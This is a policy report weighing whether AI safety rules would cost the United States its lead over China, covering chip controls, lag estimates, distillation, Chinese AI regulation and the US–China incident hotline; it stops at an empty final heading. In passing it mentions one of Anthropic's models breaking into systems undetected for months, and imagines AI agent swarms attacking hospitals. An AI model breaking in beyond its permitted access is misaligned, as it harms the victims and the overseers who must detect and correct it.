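Europe has strict digital rules and few large technology companies, so Americans debating regulation often cite it as a warning. European legislators seem to accept part of the warning, since they cited competitiveness when they postponed some of the AI Act. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an argument by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, that it is too simple to blame Europe's innovation gap on GDPR or on its newer competition rules for large platforms. Bradford points instead to fragmented markets, a shortage of risk capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty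 attracting talent from abroad.

The timing mostly supports Bradford, because Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before GDPR took effect in 2018. Europe already had privacy rules, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes GDPR as an extension and refinement of a 1995 directive, but the older rules had much weaker penalties. GDPR may well have widened an existing gap, which would fit both Bradford's argument and the venture capital studies.

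Founders' complaints also point to several causes. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for start-ups, 43% of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation mentioned shortages of AI talent and of capital for growing companies. The figure does not show how many companies actually left.

Bradford is also known for the idea of the Brussels effect, in which companies or governments elsewhere adopt the EU's rules without any treaty requiring it. A company may follow a strict market's rules everywhere if three conditions hold:

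- The market is too valuable to leave.
- The regulator is able to enforce its rules.
- Making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making separate versions.

Once the company has paid to comply, it also has a reason to want its domestic competitors to face the same rules. Other governments may also copy the law. In the published version of the review, Johnson (2024) notes that dozens of countries, including Brazil, China and India, have passed privacy laws since GDPR.

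For frontier AI, the Brussels effect should be stronger for testing than for restrictions on how people use a model. A developer usually trains a model once for the whole world and can use the same safety tests everywhere. But it can switch off a feature for European users or withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with models that could process images.

If the effect works, it weakens the race claim, because an American law causes little further delay when it requires tests that a company already carries out for Europe. This reasoning does not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own use or sells only at home.

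### What carries over to frontier AI

The French and GDPR studies mostly concern small firms and minor products, for which a fixed cost is a large burden. The same cost would be negligible for a company that spends more than $10 billion a year, so the studies' percentages should not be applied to frontier developers. They are a better guide to what might happen to start-ups and businesses that build on frontier models. However, a very bad rule is more dangerous when there are so few frontier developers. The Play Store lost almost a million apps and still had nearly two million, but losing one developer would be a serious loss for a country with only five.

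The speed of AI development also makes a mistaken rule more harmful. American satellites stayed under ITAR for 15 years, and Britain took 31 years to exempt light vehicles from the Locomotive Act. Satellite makers could survive the delay partly because their customers plan years ahead. If an AI lead is only several months, a rule that seriously slowed developers could erase it before anyone measured the damage. The satellite case is a good argument for letting an agency update the details of a rule, because the 1998 law had taken away the president's power to reclassify satellites, and officials who thought the rule was doing harm had to wait for Congress.

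ITAR and the encryption restrictions also differ from most AI safety rules because they limited sales to foreigners, who then had to buy from somebody else. A requirement to test a model doesn't drive customers away like this unless they lose patience waiting for the tests. Export controls on chips are more like those earlier rules. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found that Chinese firms affected by a 2007 American rule on exports with military uses increased research spending by 49.1% and patenting by 41.3% compared with firms whose imports narrowly escaped the rule.

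Dependence on chips is also where the older cases are least useful. French carmakers did not need British parts, and foreign programmers could write encryption software without American help. A frontier AI developer needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and the best are American designs whose export the US government can block. So as long as China cannot make, smuggle or rent enough chips, a Chinese company should find it harder to exploit an American delay than foreign encryption companies did in the 1990s.

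## Measuring the American lead over China

Recent estimates of the American lead range from about two months to ten. They differ mainly because people compare different things, such as scores on general tests, hacking ability, computing power, or the models that businesses pay for. Anyone who argues that regulation could make America lose its lead therefore has to say which lead they mean.

### How to count the months

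The usual method is to measure how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368.

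The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. If each new Chinese flagship came out two months behind and the next one followed four months later, the lag would climb from two months to six before dropping again, and would average four. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. That average and Raschka's figure of 64 days at release could easily both be correct.

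Both figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, as a stand-in for comparing China with the United States. This works at present because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. If a Chinese developer had a stronger closed model, the American lead would be shorter than either figure.

Tests of particular skills and tests whose questions developers cannot see often show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both cover hacking ability.

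| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model on a general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January on a general index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
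| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| David Sacks, June 2026 | His own judgement | 6 to 9 months |

A developer can train on public questions, sometimes by accident, or pick methods that raise its scores on them, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work. But the comparison uses only about 110 scores, so the exact number of months is not very reliable.

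In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, reported that the best American model it tried solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best model from China's DeepSeek. The department also promotes American AI abroad, which is a reason to treat the finding with caution, but the British institute, which has less of a stake, found a gap too.

It is less clear whether the lead is growing. In June 2025 Sacks put it at three to six months, so by his account it had grown by the time of the warning Moriarty reported a year later. But AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

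A six-month lag in hacking ability also protects defenders less than it may seem to. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Points and percentages

Some estimates give the gap in points, which are hard to interpret without knowing how fast the leaders are improving. On October 23, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot's model scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had grown because American companies had released better models.

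Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reported an even smaller gap, with the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. It used ratings from people who compare two anonymous answers and choose the one they prefer. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage means little by itself. With ratings of around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which under the scale's formula gives the American model a 56% chance of winning a comparison, a real but modest advantage. The size of the advantage also depends on what people ask, because two models may do equally well on an easy question and very differently on a day's programming.

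The amount of progress in a month can change. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so a three-month lead now may contain as much progress as a six-month lead did in 2025. The lead could therefore stay the same in months while Chinese models fell further behind in capability.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Heritage Foundation cited new models from Moonshot and Z.ai as evidence that China had nearly caught up. 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary for the Chinese site ifeng, that K3 had cut the gap from over a year to about four months. Raschka similarly puts K3 95 days behind at release, but his figures don't support an earlier gap of over a year. For instance, he puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025.

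SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, argued in August that K3 and GLM-5.3 could already handle many of the coding tasks that people pay for. It also warned that each benchmark suits only the models of its own era. On its combined score for older tests, DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, but that result is weak evidence of how the two countries compare on the much harder tasks of 2026.

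Opinion soon swung the other way. For more than two months after K3, Chinese developers released mostly smaller, faster models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all brought out new flagships. 佘 describes people in China asking whether the country's models were finished. Then K3.1 Pro came out in October, and opinion shifted again. A legislator who set policy by the latest release would have changed course twice in four months, so the average lead over a year or so is a safer basis for a law.

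### What unreleased models do to the comparison

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Developers on both sides reach scores in private before releasing their models, so the lead inside the laboratories can be longer or shorter than the public one.

The private lead is *G* + *A* − *C*, where *G* is the public lag, *A* is how long the American developer kept its model to itself, and *C* is how long the Chinese developer kept a model of equal ability to itself. If the public lag is three months, and the American model was held back for three months and the Chinese one for one, the private lead would be five months. Outsiders rarely know *A* or *C*. Even the public lag depends on which release date is used. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro 12 days before it released the weights, so Raschka's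 result is 64 days if measured to the release of the weights and 52 if measured to the start of sales.

This affects how to judge a rule that delays releases. If the government reviews an American model for 30 days and the company would otherwise have released it at once, the public lead, *G*, falls by 30 days and *A* rises by the same amount. The private lead is unchanged unless the review also slows research. The public lead is the relevant measure for someone worried about losing customers, while the private lead matters more to someone worried that China will be first to automate AI research.

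### Why the United States is ahead

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the American lead to chips. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. Alexander's estimate of ten to one and Parrack's later estimate of nine to one are higher, partly because the estimates have different dates and count different things.

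Export controls raise the price Chinese companies pay for computing power, by around 60% according to the project's tentative estimate. Public reports suggested that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. If they would have paid the American price without the controls, they were buying about 16% as much new computing power as American companies (1 ÷ (4 × 1.6)). China's existing computing power was already close to that fraction of America's, so the project expected the ratio to stay about the same through 2027.

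The computing power available to a single developer matters more than the national total. By the project's estimates, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If Beijing pooled most of China's chips, one Chinese project could have about 10% of the world total, against 15% to 20% for the leading American company. The American advantage would then be less than two to one, even though American companies together still had five times as many chips.

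In tests, Chinese models lag by less than the gap in computing power alone would suggest. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as Alexander assumes, OpenAI's fivefold to tenfold advantage over DeepSeek should put it roughly eight months to two years ahead, but the measured lag is mostly between three and ten months. Either computing power matters less than Alexander assumes, or Chinese developers make up much of the difference in other ways.

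Talent may be one Chinese advantage. China graduates about twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States, although American companies also recruit from the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project doubts that this matters much, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In its model, even a thousandfold increase in the number of top researchers would make progress only 25 times faster. This may understate the importance of talent. If smaller increases followed the same proportional pattern, four times as many researchers would make progress about 1.9 times faster, which is about as much as AI has contributed at Anthropic.

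Companies learn about each other's methods by reading papers, questioning each other's models and hiring each other's staff. The project thinks these leaks are why all the leading companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Tighter secrecy would help the leader, but many researchers would soon leave a company that isolated them on a secure base and took away their phones.

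Money also helps to sustain the lead, and Chinese developers are doing better commercially than their test scores suggest. Willison noted that K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also found Chinese models much cheaper. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects businesses to use more open models for repetitive work, and argues that the long-term contest is more about economics than ability because developers need revenue to attract more investment. A Chinese model could therefore take a large share of routine work without ever being the best, and speeding up American releases would do little to prevent that.

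### Which chips China can buy

Since January 15, 2026, American companies have been able to apply to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, with officials deciding case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to show that the sales will not delay American orders and to have an independent American laboratory check the chips. It also limits shipments of a product to China to half of what the company has shipped to American customers. Officials presume they will deny applications to sell stronger chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

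Chinese companies could avoid some of these limits by using data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in its May guidance that exporters need a licence to supply the controlled chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Chinese companies could still rent chips that somebody else owned.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts such renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until February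 17, 2027, to get a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s at one data centre or a group of linked ones. At half their top speed, 760 chips would need about ten months to perform the 10²⁵ operations of the EU's threshold. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites, which is awkward for training a large model but fine for serving customers. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train models in China and serve customers from abroad.

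Smuggling weakens all of these rules. SemiAnalysis says its data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is about a million chips.

Congress may soon tighten the limits. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it. The other two bills in the package are the Chip Security Act, which would help officials find out where exported chips end up, and the Match Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt American limits on chip-making equipment. Beijing called the package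 a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 the last committee chairman whose approval the bills needed agreed to attach them to the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the ban has a good chance of becoming law. The administration can now choose to approve a Blackwell sale, and the ban would remove that option.

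### The case for selling chips

Jensen Huang and others argue that selling chips to China preserves American influence. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips write software for them, which makes it harder for those programmers to switch to Huawei's. The sales also help Nvidia pay for its next generation of chips, while a ban leaves the Chinese market to its competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the government's aim of promoting "the global adoption of American technology" even as it announced the November restrictions in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

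Some evidence supports this view. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese firms responded to an earlier export rule by doing more research, and American satellite makers probably lost sales when Congress restricted exports. The controls are also costing American companies money now. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the November rule.

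But China can't quickly replace the chips it can't buy. According to the AI Futures Project, Huawei's best system needed about twice as much silicon and memory to match the performance of Nvidia's, and still relied on wafers (the silicon discs that become chips) from Taiwan. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, lacks the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The project expected China to produce large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforced its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well and covered equipment too. If that is roughly right, a ban sends customers to Huawei long before it can supply them with enough good chips.

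The argument that selling chips preserves American influence is stronger for countries other than China. A data centre in Brazil that cannot get Nvidia chips may buy Huawei's in a few years, and selling to it poses less risk to the American lead in the meantime. The argument also matters more to people who see the race as a contest for market share. For someone who measures the lead by how many months Chinese models trail American ones, it is hard to justify selling China chips, the main thing its developers lack.

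### Chips compared with safety rules

Alexander's assumption also allows a rough comparison between the effects of chip policy and safety rules on the American lead. Multiplying China's computing power by *k* shortens the lead by 12 to 24 months × log₁₀(*k*), and dividing it by *k* lengthens the lead by the same amount.

| Change | Approximate effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| Safety rules raise American training costs by 2% | 3 to 6 days shorter |
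| Required 60-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 months shorter by the time AI fully automates AI research |
| China gets a third more computing power | 1.5 to 3 months shorter |
| China's computing power doubles | 4 to 7 months shorter |
| Better enforcement halves China's computing power | 4 to 7 months longer |

The figures for safety rules assume that China doesn't slow down as well. Those for chips assume that the change lasts long enough to affect new models, which might take a year or more. None of the figures is precise, but the difference between the first row and the last three is large enough to remain even if they are far off. Testing and reporting rules threaten the lead far less than chip sales do. A waiting period reduces the lead substantially by this measure, about as much as letting China have a third more computing power.

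This is awkward for anyone who cites China as a reason to oppose safety tests but favors selling it more chips. It also strengthens the case for Amodei's plan to combine a waiting period with tighter export controls. Better enforcement need not be expensive. The AI Futures Project estimated that the bureau enforcing the controls had an annual budget of only $200 million, and cited a recommendation from the think tank CNAS to spend another $57 million on enforcement. The project thought enforcement could decide whether the American lead shrank almost to nothing by 2030 or remained strong until 2035.

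### Distillation and theft

A follower can also shorten the lead without more chips by distilling a rival's model. It asks that model many difficult questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the results of the leader's research without having to repeat the failed experiments.

Training a model on a rival's outputs can be cheap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion, about half a percent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. That would cost $1.6 million at Claude Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens. A data set of that size could do a lot to improve a model's reasoning or coding after the main training run, but it cannot replace that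 run.

佘 reports that three American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all stepped up their accusations or countermeasures in the months after K3. Moonshot replied that K3's improvement came mainly from its own design changes, and listed several. Both accounts could be true, since a company can invent a better design and still train the model partly on answers from another company's model. 佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese progress depends on distillation, because Moonshot improved its model after the American companies had strengthened their defences. This is some evidence for Moonshot's account, but the company could have used answers collected earlier or got round the new defences.

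Nobody has a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead, and it doesn't work on a model that outsiders cannot use. A developer that keeps its best model in-house for longer gives its rivals less to copy but gives up the revenue from selling that model.

Stealing the weights is much worse for the leader, because a thief can take even an unreleased model. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run it, and the victim could regain some of its lead with the next model. But the thief could also use the stolen model to speed up its own research. If the private lead was five months, one successful theft could remove most of it at once. That is more than a 60-day waiting period would shorten the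 lead by the time AI fully automated AI research.

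## Judging how China would respond

The race argument holds only if the rival keeps its speed while the leader slows down. Chinese companies face more legal obstacles before they can launch a chatbot than American ones do, although few of these obstacles slow their research. Beijing's aims for AI are harder to determine than its rules. American politicians often take China's speed for granted because they assume that its developers work without rules and that Beijing wants the same thing from AI as Silicon Valley does.

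### What a Chinese developer must do

In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) sees a "China-shaped hole" in the American debate. Americans tend to treat China as the last and hardest country to bring into a system that democracies must build first, even though China already has an extensive system of its own.

China built its AI rules in stages. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover chatbots and similar services offered to the public in China.

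To launch a chatbot in China, a company first checks its training data and drops any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then runs the tests in the country's technical standard, which use one bank of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer. Next it files a security assessment with the CAC's local office, where officials try the model themselves before the national office decides. Although the process is legally a registration, a company that fails cannot open its service to the public, so in practice it is an approval regime of the kind that David Sacks opposes in the United States.

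If the chatbot produces illegal content after launch, the company must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

Approval can be slow. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only on August 31, more than five months later. Part of that wait was for the Interim Measures, which took effect in mid-August. The process has since become more routine, and the CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. By comparison, the voluntary American review under President Trump's June 2026 order lasts at most 30 days.

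### Political control and frontier safety

The standard behind the assessment lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country. The other four are discrimination, unfair business practices, harm to people's privacy and other rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The compulsory keyword library and the refusal tests concentrate on the first two groups, which means much of the assessment serves political control.

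Nearly all of this concerns what a model writes. The compulsory questions don't test whether it can break into a hospital's network or get around its developer's controls. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer can train a very powerful model and use it for research without filing anything under those rules.

| Chinese measure | Since | Burden on developers | Main purpose |
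|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Mostly paperwork | Watching over public opinion, with some consumer protection |
| Security assessment before public release | August 2023 | Can delay a launch by months | Largely political control |
| Duty to stop illegal content and correct the model | August 2023 | Filters, staff and retraining | Largely political control |
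| Labelling | September 2025 | Modest engineering work | Preventing fraud and false information |
| Industry safety commitments | December 2024 | Whatever each company decides | Safety |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Little directly | A legal basis for closer supervision |

China addresses frontier risks mainly in voluntary documents. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, promised to test their models for dangers, protect their data and systems, and support research on frontier safety. In September 2025, a government-backed standards committee revised its safety framework to include loss of control and AI help with weapons, but the precautions it recommends are voluntary. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed scheme in July 2025, with "red lines" that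 a model should not cross.

The Cybersecurity Law's new clause, which took effect on January 1, 2026, directs the state to support AI research and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no test that a model must pass and no limit on training. Beijing could use it to justify stricter rules later.

The safety performance of Chinese models suggests that the voluntary promises have had a limited effect so far. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese models lagged behind American ones in basic protections, such as resisting users' attempts to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Chan studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

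Chinese law disproves the claim that China has no rules, but American legislators cannot infer from it that Chinese research would slow down alongside American research. The assessment mostly affects release dates in China, so it is most like an American rule that delays a product while engineers keep working on the next model.

### Whether China wants the same prize

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley see the goal as building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. They think the first country to build it may gain a permanent advantage. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers instead aim to use AI throughout the economy.

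China's "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and public services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets with models several months behind the best.

Spending supports the same conclusion. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Chan also describes heavy support for robots, which are a priority in China's latest five-year plan and a target of a $138 billion state venture fund. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

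In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan summed up the Chinese view as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". R. David Edelman, a former White House official also on the podcast, agreed that the race is an oversimplification. But he thought the idea of a race was more deeply built into Chinese politics and economics, while Americans used it more to justify policies they already wanted. This complicates Chan's summary, because a government can compete fiercely without competing for AGI.

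Some Chinese companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has repeatedly called it the company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI the company's main objective in February 2025 and later said it was only a step towards superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so people on both sides of this argument can cite it.

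Chan himself attributes part of China's focus on efficiency and use to a shortage of chips and capital. This is the weakest point in the case for relaxing about China's aims, because a company that cannot afford an enormous training run will naturally emphasise cheap models, and might change its strategy if it could buy the chips. China is also working hard to become self-sufficient in chips, an effort Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, up from 10% or less before 2023.

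On the evidence so far, Beijing is not spending as if it expected the first country to reach AGI to win everything. That might change if officials saw AI begin to transform military power or research. A two-month US delay alone would be unlikely to change Beijing's spending, since China's plans don't depend on having the best model in any given quarter.

### Whether slowing the leader slows the follower

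In September 2026, Trump argued that slower American progress would help China, while others argued that it would slow China too. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) compares the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water skier, who slows down when the boat does. The argument is that Chinese developers depend on training their models on the outputs of American ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes this dependence to China's limited computing power.

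A simple model helps show what the comparison assumes. The unit of progress is one month of the leader's normal work, so the leader's usual speed, *r*, is 1. Each month the rival makes *s* months of progress through its own research and closes a fraction *k* of the remaining gap by copying. The gap, *G*, stops changing when *r* = *s* + *kG*. The rival then needs *G*/*r* months to reach the leader's present level, so the lead settles at (1/*k*) × (1 − *s*/*r*) months.

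The table applies this to three imaginary rivals, each of which starts five months behind a leader that then slows down by 20%.

| Rival | What happens to the five-month lead |
|---|---|
| Only copies (*s* = 0, *k* = 0.2) | It stays at five months |
| Makes half its progress by itself (*s* = 0.5, *k* = 0.1) | It gradually falls to just under four months |
| Copies nothing and works at the leader's normal speed (*s* = 1, *k* = 0) | It falls by a month every five months and disappears after 25 |

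All three rivals stay exactly five months behind until the slowdown, so a steady gap between American and Chinese models can't show how much China depends on American progress.

The way Chinese companies work is better evidence. Chan takes their copying seriously but says it does not fully explain their progress. DeepSeek developed a method that reduces the computation a model needs for long texts, and other Chinese developers adopted it. Moonshot designed its own method for the same problem, and American researchers recognise some of this published work as real innovation. The case of a rival that only copies therefore describes China poorly. The middle case is probably closer, but nobody knows the true values of *s* and *k*.

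The argument could also fail because of timing. After the leader slows down, a follower can keep learning from models already on the market, so it may slow very little at first. If it caught up, it would have to advance without a leader to learn from, but by then the United States would have lost its lead.

More chips, or the theft of an unreleased model, would raise *s*, the rival's own speed, and make a slowdown riskier for the leader.

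A rule that delays public release gives Chinese companies less to copy for a while, but a waiting period that only stops the developer from using its new model for research might help them. The developer could still sell the model to the public during the wait, and a Chinese company that got access through false accounts could train on its answers or use it for research straight away. Dwarkesh Patel's version, in which the wait starts only at public release, would make this more likely. The rule could reduce the problem by requiring developers to verify their customers' identities and block the most useful research abilities during the wait, though neither measure would stop everyone.

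### Chinese reactions to the American debate

Most public comments by Chinese officials and experts on an American slowdown have reached foreign readers through state media. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Chen (2026) reported several reactions in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in Global Times, a newspaper the Communist Party controls.

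Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded to Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that American worries about China were pushing safety and long-term risks aside. He added that AI governance should not become a way to lock in one country's advantage. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, said that the United States would not hold back China's progress.

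Global Times has an interest in presenting China as the responsible party, so these comments are better evidence of the position Beijing wants to promote than of its leaders' private plans. Still, Xin's objection addresses the core of Amodei's proposal, which is to slow down while preserving the American lead, partly by denying China chips. Chinese officials can reasonably read this as a plan to keep China behind, and if they do, they have little reason to slow down in return.

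Chinese officials have also asked for more regulation. Xi Jinping called for strong oversight at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. On September 23, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Security Council for "a consensus-based global governance framework". Requiring consensus would let China, or any other member, block rules it disliked. Neither man offered to slow Chinese development.

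Some Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its advantage, Asia Times reported in July. They expected more American controls, which they thought would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Recent chip purchases fit that expectation. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese chips were "probably many years behind".

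### The September meeting and the hotline

The two governments had begun to talk about AI risks before the September debate. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Trump and Xi agreed on a new government dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026.

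Trade officials took charge of the new talks. Researchers at Fudan University expected this to draw the discussion towards export controls, but the Americans kept chip controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 20, Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson described the AI talks as the first under the two countries' trade consultations, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

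Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American announcement with the one from China's State Council, and the two match closely except in what they call the technology. Both governments promised another round of talks by the end of November.

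The channel soon became known as a hotline, after the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It could be useful in an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese hospitals or power companies, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered it. A quick, credible message from Washington could prevent retaliation and might also help the victims stop the attack.

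But a government can only pass on what it knows. Anthropic took months to find a break-in by one of its own models, so an American official might have nothing to report until long after a Chinese victim had noticed the damage. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain. Nearly two months later, public statements still didn't indicate who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

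The hotline doesn't slow AI development in either country. At the time of the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would let each side share its best methods for testing models before release and keeping people in control, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it includes no commitment to slow development.

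Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should always take part in decisions about major military action. This would extend an understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), from the state news agency, reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Without a common text, it would be hard to tell when either country had broken the agreement.

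Trump also rejected global rules on AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A few days earlier, his administration had tightened limits on Chinese access to chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a warm meeting that left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

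### Who should slow down first

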